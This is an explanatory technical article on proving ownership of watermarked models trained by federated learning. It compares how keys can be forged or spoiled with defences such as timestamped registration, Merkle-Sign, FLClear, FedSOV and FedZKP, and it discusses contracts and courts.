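A hospital that finds its watermark in a suspect model can be confident about the model's origin because it knows it chose the key before training and kept it secret. A judge, arbitrator or buyer doesn't know either of these things. They see only that the key works on the model, and a thief may also be able to produce a key that works.

The small probabilities given earlier for chance matches are not enough to prove ownership, because they hold only if the claimant fixed its key before seeing the model.

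### Forging a key and adding a second watermark

A thief can present a model's ordinary mistakes as triggers, or produce mistakes to order with adversarial examples.

Bit messages are even easier to forge. *FedSOV* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any weights and any message, someone can find a matrix that extracts that message from those weights. The forger doesn't have to change or train the model.

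Suppose the four weights that carry a watermark are 0.10, 0.13, 0.11 and −0.12, and a thief wants the first bit to be 1. The thief draws four random numbers, say 1, −2, 1 and 1. The projection is 0.10 − 0.26 + 0.11 − 0.12 = −0.17, so the bit reads 0. Reversing the signs of the four random numbers gives +0.17, and the bit reads 1. The thief does the same for every other bit. (The example in *FedSOV* uses similar weights. Its published matrix gives every bit the wrong way round, but reversing all the signs corrects it.)

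If a thief forges a key without changing the stolen model, the key also works on the owner's copy. If the thief instead trains a second watermark into the stolen model, the owner can produce a copy without that watermark. This supports the owner's claim only if the owner can show that this copy is older.

*FLClear* tested this kind of overwriting. After 50 rounds, the real client's picture still had a structural similarity of 0.80 to 0.94 across the four tasks, and the attacker's picture was always less clear. The attack also lowered accuracy on MNIST to 85.31%. However, a clearer picture is weak evidence of who embedded theirs first, since a thief with more data might produce a sharper one.

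### What the verifier could do with the key

A FedIPR client has to reveal its key to prove its claim, and anyone who learns the key can present it as their own or use it to erase the watermark. *Merkle-Sign* (2022) calls the erasure a spoil attack. For a watermark of the type Uchida and colleagues introduced, replacing the marked weights with random numbers took about 21 milliseconds.

Spoiling one author's triggers can also damage other authors' watermarks. In experiments with 50 to 200 authors and three common kinds of trigger, only 59% to 71% of the watermarks could still be verified after an attack on one author's triggers. Watermarks stored in the weights were less affected. *Merkle-Sign* therefore adds a trigger generator that the clients train together, and at least 98% of the watermarks made with it survived.

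Threshold watermarking avoids revealing the key, because the clients can run the test with their separate shares of it. The other remedies either timestamp the key or let a client prove that it holds a secret without revealing it.

### Registration before training

The owner can compute a hash of its key and publish it with a time stamp before training begins. The hash doesn't reveal the key. In a dispute, the owner shows the key, and anyone can check that it gives the same hash. A thief who forges a key after stealing the model can't produce an equally early record. According to Lansari and colleagues, the time stamp could come from an authorised time server or a network of computers that agree on a shared record.

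Registering a key proves, to anyone who trusts the time stamp, that the key existed by a certain date. It doesn't prove that whoever registered the key owns the model. A client could register its own triggers before training, plant them in the model and later make an ownership claim as strong as the real owner's.

Someone could also register a million keys and reveal only one that happens to fit. This could well work with 20-bit messages, so a verifier should require longer messages or count how many keys each claimant has registered.

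### Merkle-Sign: one dated record for all authors

*Merkle-Sign* combines the authors' registrations in a hash tree, which condenses many values into one by hashing them in pairs. Suppose the authors are a server and two hospitals. A toy hash of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is the last two digits of $3a + 5b$.

| Item | Its hash | Combined with its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Server's key | 12 | 3 × 12 + 5 × 47 = 271, giving 71 |
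| Hospital 1's key | 47 | |
| Hospital 2's key | 83 | 3 × 83 + 5 × 30 = 399, giving 99 |
| Description of the network | 30 | |

Combining 71 and 99 gives 708, or 08. The server signs this value, the root, and publishes it with the date. To prove its claim later, hospital 1 reveals its key and the numbers 12 and 99. A verifier hashes the key to get 47, combines it with 12 to get 71, and combines that with 99 to get 08. Hospital 2's key stays secret. Real hashes are much longer and practically impossible to reverse, and doubling the number of authors adds only one number to each proof.

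Each hospital also signs the hash of its key, so the server can't invent an entry in a hospital's name. If an eavesdropper spoils hospital 1's watermark, another author can show its own watermark. Both entries lead to the same root, which proves that hospital 1 was on the list of authors when the server published it. With 200 authors, this recovery took less than a second.

A claimant proves that its key was on the list by a certain date and that its watermark is in the model. Members of a public community check this evidence and vote, so no single arbitrator decides. The model's authors still have to trust the server, which receives every key and embeds the watermarks. *Merkle-Sign*'s security proof also assumes that nobody can find another key that works on the model. Finding one is easy when the watermark is a bit message, so the evidence must include the date.

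### Trigger images built from a secret key

*Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* limits which trigger sets a claimant can present. The owner divides a blank image into patches and picks a secret order of patches and a secret order of labels. With four patches numbered 0 to 3 and three classes, the key might be patches 2, 0, 3 and labels 1, 2, 0. The trigger images are then:

- noise in patch 2, with label 1;
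- the same noise in patches 2 and 0, with label 2;
- the same noise in patches 2, 0 and 3, with label 0.

The owner repeats this with other noise patterns. In the experiments, images had 16 patches and the models had ten classes. The owner trained each model on 100 such images and tested it on 1,000 made with the same key. The models gave at least 98.9% of the test images the intended label.

The paper's evidence against forgery is an estimate that trying every key would take about 3,170 years, at 0.01 seconds per image and 1,000 images per key. That figure matches the $10^{10}$ possible ways to label ten images, but there are about $10^{17}$ keys, and trying them all would take 33 billion years.

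But a thief can choose an order of patches, show the model ten images and record its answers as the labels, instead of guessing them. The scheme requires ten different labels, and random answers would all differ about once in 2,750 attempts. At the same speed, 2,750 attempts take less than five minutes.

The thief's key would fit only one noise pattern, so a verifier could expose it by drawing new noise and checking whether the key still predicts the labels. The genuine key should pass this test. Models without the watermark gave the intended labels for at most 11% of the owner's images, close to the 10% expected by chance.

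In the published protocol, the owner gives the images to a fully trusted arbitrator, who needs access only to the suspect model's online service. The owner shows some of the images and keeps the rest for later disputes. Keeping some back offers little protection here, because anyone who sees one image from each class can work out the whole key. Each image has one more patch than the one before it, and its label is known.

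### Forgery tests on FLClear

*FLClear* reports tests in which attackers who had the model and understood the scheme searched for a vector that would make the transposed model output either the client's picture or an unrelated one. Each test consisted of 300 attempts.

They never produced an unrelated picture with a similarity of 0.3 or more. They had more success with the client's own picture, as the table shows for one group of settings. The figures in brackets are for models trained without the contrastive loss, which is meant to stop wrong keys from working.

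| Similarity required | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25.0% (99.7%) | 9.3% (100%) | 0.7% (100%) | 0.3% (100%) |
| 0.5 | 22.0% (68.0%) | 0% (37.3%) | 0% (48.3%) | 0% (65.7%) |
| 0.7 | 16.3% (67.0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (36.0%) | 0% (0.7%) |
| 0.9 | 0% (55.3%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (21.0%) | 0% (0%) |

With other settings, forgers succeeded in up to 36.7% of attempts on MNIST when the required similarity was 0.7. No attempt succeeded on any task when the required similarity was 0.9 and the model was trained with the contrastive loss.

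A similarity limit of 0.9 can also reject the real owner. After 40% of the weights were pruned, the genuine picture had a similarity of only 0.61 on Fashion-MNIST, but 0.96 on MNIST. Clients therefore need a separate limit for each task and should agree on it before a dispute.

The tests also restricted forgers more than a real dispute might, letting them change only the vector, which has ten or 100 numbers. A claimant also supplies the normalisation statistics that the verifier inserts into the transposed model. A forger could invent those too, and would then have many more numbers to adjust. Clients can't register the statistics before training, which produces them, but could register them as soon as it ends.

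### FedSOV: proving ownership with a signature

FedSOV uses digital signatures. A client signs messages with its private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the client's public key.

1. Before training, each client sends its public key to the server.
2. The server joins the public keys into a list and computes its hash.
3. All clients embed the hash in the model by FedIPR's method, with a matrix and location that are public.
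4. In a dispute, the verifier reads the hash from the suspect model and compares it with the hash of the list.
5. The verifier sends the client a random message. The client signs it, and the verifier checks the signature with a public key from the list.

The client signs a message from the verifier to prove that it holds a private key matching an entry on the list, without revealing the key. An eavesdropper can't reuse the signature because the next verifier will send a different message. Signing takes about 11 milliseconds and checking the signature takes about 40. The hash has the same length for any number of clients. Detection stayed above 99% as Yang and colleagues added clients.

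The verifier has to tolerate some damaged bits, which a thief could exploit. For a 2,048-bit hash, the limit is about 365 wrong bits, or 82.1% correct. A thief could change 365 bits to bring the watermark closer to the hash of its own list, and the verifier would tolerate another 365 mismatches. The thief's hash could therefore differ from the original in up to 730 bits. Two unrelated hashes differ in about 1,024 bits, and the chance that they differ in 730 or fewer is below $2^{-128}$.

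This protection also depends on fixing the matrix in advance. If the verifier accepted a matrix from the claimant, a thief could construct one that extracts the hash of their own list from the unchanged model.

### FedZKP: proving knowledge of a secret

The same researchers also developed *FedZKP*, in which clients replace the signature with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces a verifier that the client knows a secret without revealing anything about it.

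Each client has a secret list $s$ of zeros and ones, and a secret error list $e$ that contains a fixed number of ones. It publishes a random matrix $A$ and the result

$$y = A s \oplus e$$

where $\oplus$ adds entry by entry and counts 1 + 1 as 0. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equation for $s$. With them, no efficient method is known. The clients embed a hash of all the published values in the model, and the verifier first checks this hash much as in FedSOV.

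In each round of the proof, the client draws new random lists $v$ and $f$ and a random shuffle $\pi$. It then seals three values so that it can't change them later: $t_0 = Av \oplus f$ together with the shuffle, $t_1 = \pi(f)$, and $t_2 = \pi(f \oplus e)$. The verifier picks two at random for the client to open.

| Values opened | What the verifier can calculate | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ and $t_1$ | $Av$ | $A$ can produce this result |
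| $t_0$ and $t_2$ | $A(v \oplus s)$, using $y$ | $A$ can produce this result |
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | $\pi(e)$ | It contains the right number of ones |

The random list $v$ hides $s$, and the shuffle hides where the errors are. A cheater can prepare for only two of the three checks, so they pass each round with probability at most 2/3. The chance of passing every round is at most 1.7% for ten rounds and about $1.5 \times 10^{-53}$ for 300. With a matrix of 600 rows, 300 rounds took 2.2 seconds to generate and 17.9 seconds to check.

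A recording of the proof wouldn't convince anyone but the verifier, because someone who knew the verifier's choices in advance could fake it. A court would have to make the choices itself or trust whoever made them. With FedSOV, anyone can check the signature later.

In both schemes, the clients have to trust the server to follow the protocol and the verifier to report the result honestly. Because the location, matrix and hash are public, outsiders can also target the watermark. *FedZKP* reports that adding enough noise to defeat a 2,048-bit watermark lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 78.6%. A thief with training data might lose less accuracy by training the model to carry the hash of the thief's own list, since honest clients embed theirs with a loss of less than two points. The security proofs don't cover this attack because they assume that a thief changes only a limited number of bits. Clients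 should therefore also register the hash with a time stamp.

| Method | What the claimant proves | Who can be convinced | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | It had the key by a certain date | Anyone who sees the key | The time-stamping service |
| Merkle-Sign | Its key was on the list by a certain date, and its watermark is in the model | A community that votes | The server, the time stamps and most voters |
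| Triggers from a secret key | The model gives the labels set by the key | An arbitrator who can query the model | The arbitrator |
| FLClear | The model draws the claimant's picture | A verifier with the model's weights | The verifier, who sees the key |
| FedSOV | It holds a private key on the list in the model | Anyone with the model's weights | The server and clients who created the list |
| FedZKP | It knows a secret behind the list in the model | The verifier who runs the proof | The server, the clients and the verifier |

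### When several honest parties claim the model

If all five hospitals pass FedZKP's test, each has shown that its public value was on the list, but not that it helped train the model. Every client embeds the same hash, so a hospital that joined the list and then did nothing would also pass.

Separate client watermarks, as in FedIPR, are somewhat better evidence that a client participated, but as explained earlier, they don't prove that the client did useful work or measure how much it contributed.

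The technical evidence also can't establish who is entitled to the model. *FedZKP* and *FedSOV* both assume that the server has contributed too little to be an owner. *FedZKP*'s clients check that the list contains the expected number of entries, but a server could still join as an invented client. *WAFFLE* assumes instead that the server acts for the sole owner. The facts of a project or its contracts may support either view.

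A watermark match doesn't show that anyone used the model unlawfully. The person running it may have bought a licence, or a hospital may have had the right to sell its copy. In tracing schemes, a dishonest server could have leaked the copy to frame a client.

### Courts, contracts and standards

*FedZKP* and *FedSOV* name courts and notaries as possible verifiers. They also suggest that a standards institute could publish the settings everyone uses, which would stop claimants from choosing a matrix that suits them. Neither paper gives an example of a court acting as verifier or an institute publishing settings.

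None of the works cited above reports a court decision, a commercial contract or a technical standard that accepts a model watermark as proof of ownership. They are technical studies that don't review case law or business practice, so such examples may still exist. Software support for watermarking is recent. In 2023, Lansari and colleagues found no watermarking tool in any of the nine federated learning frameworks they listed, including FATE, whose documentation now lists FedIPR.

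The five hospitals can reduce their dependence on outside rules by signing a contract before training. It could state who owns the model, who may sell it and how they will divide the revenue. It could also specify the watermark test, the required score, where they will register their keys and who will verify a claim. A match would be evidence under terms they had all accepted, although the contract wouldn't bind a thief outside the group.
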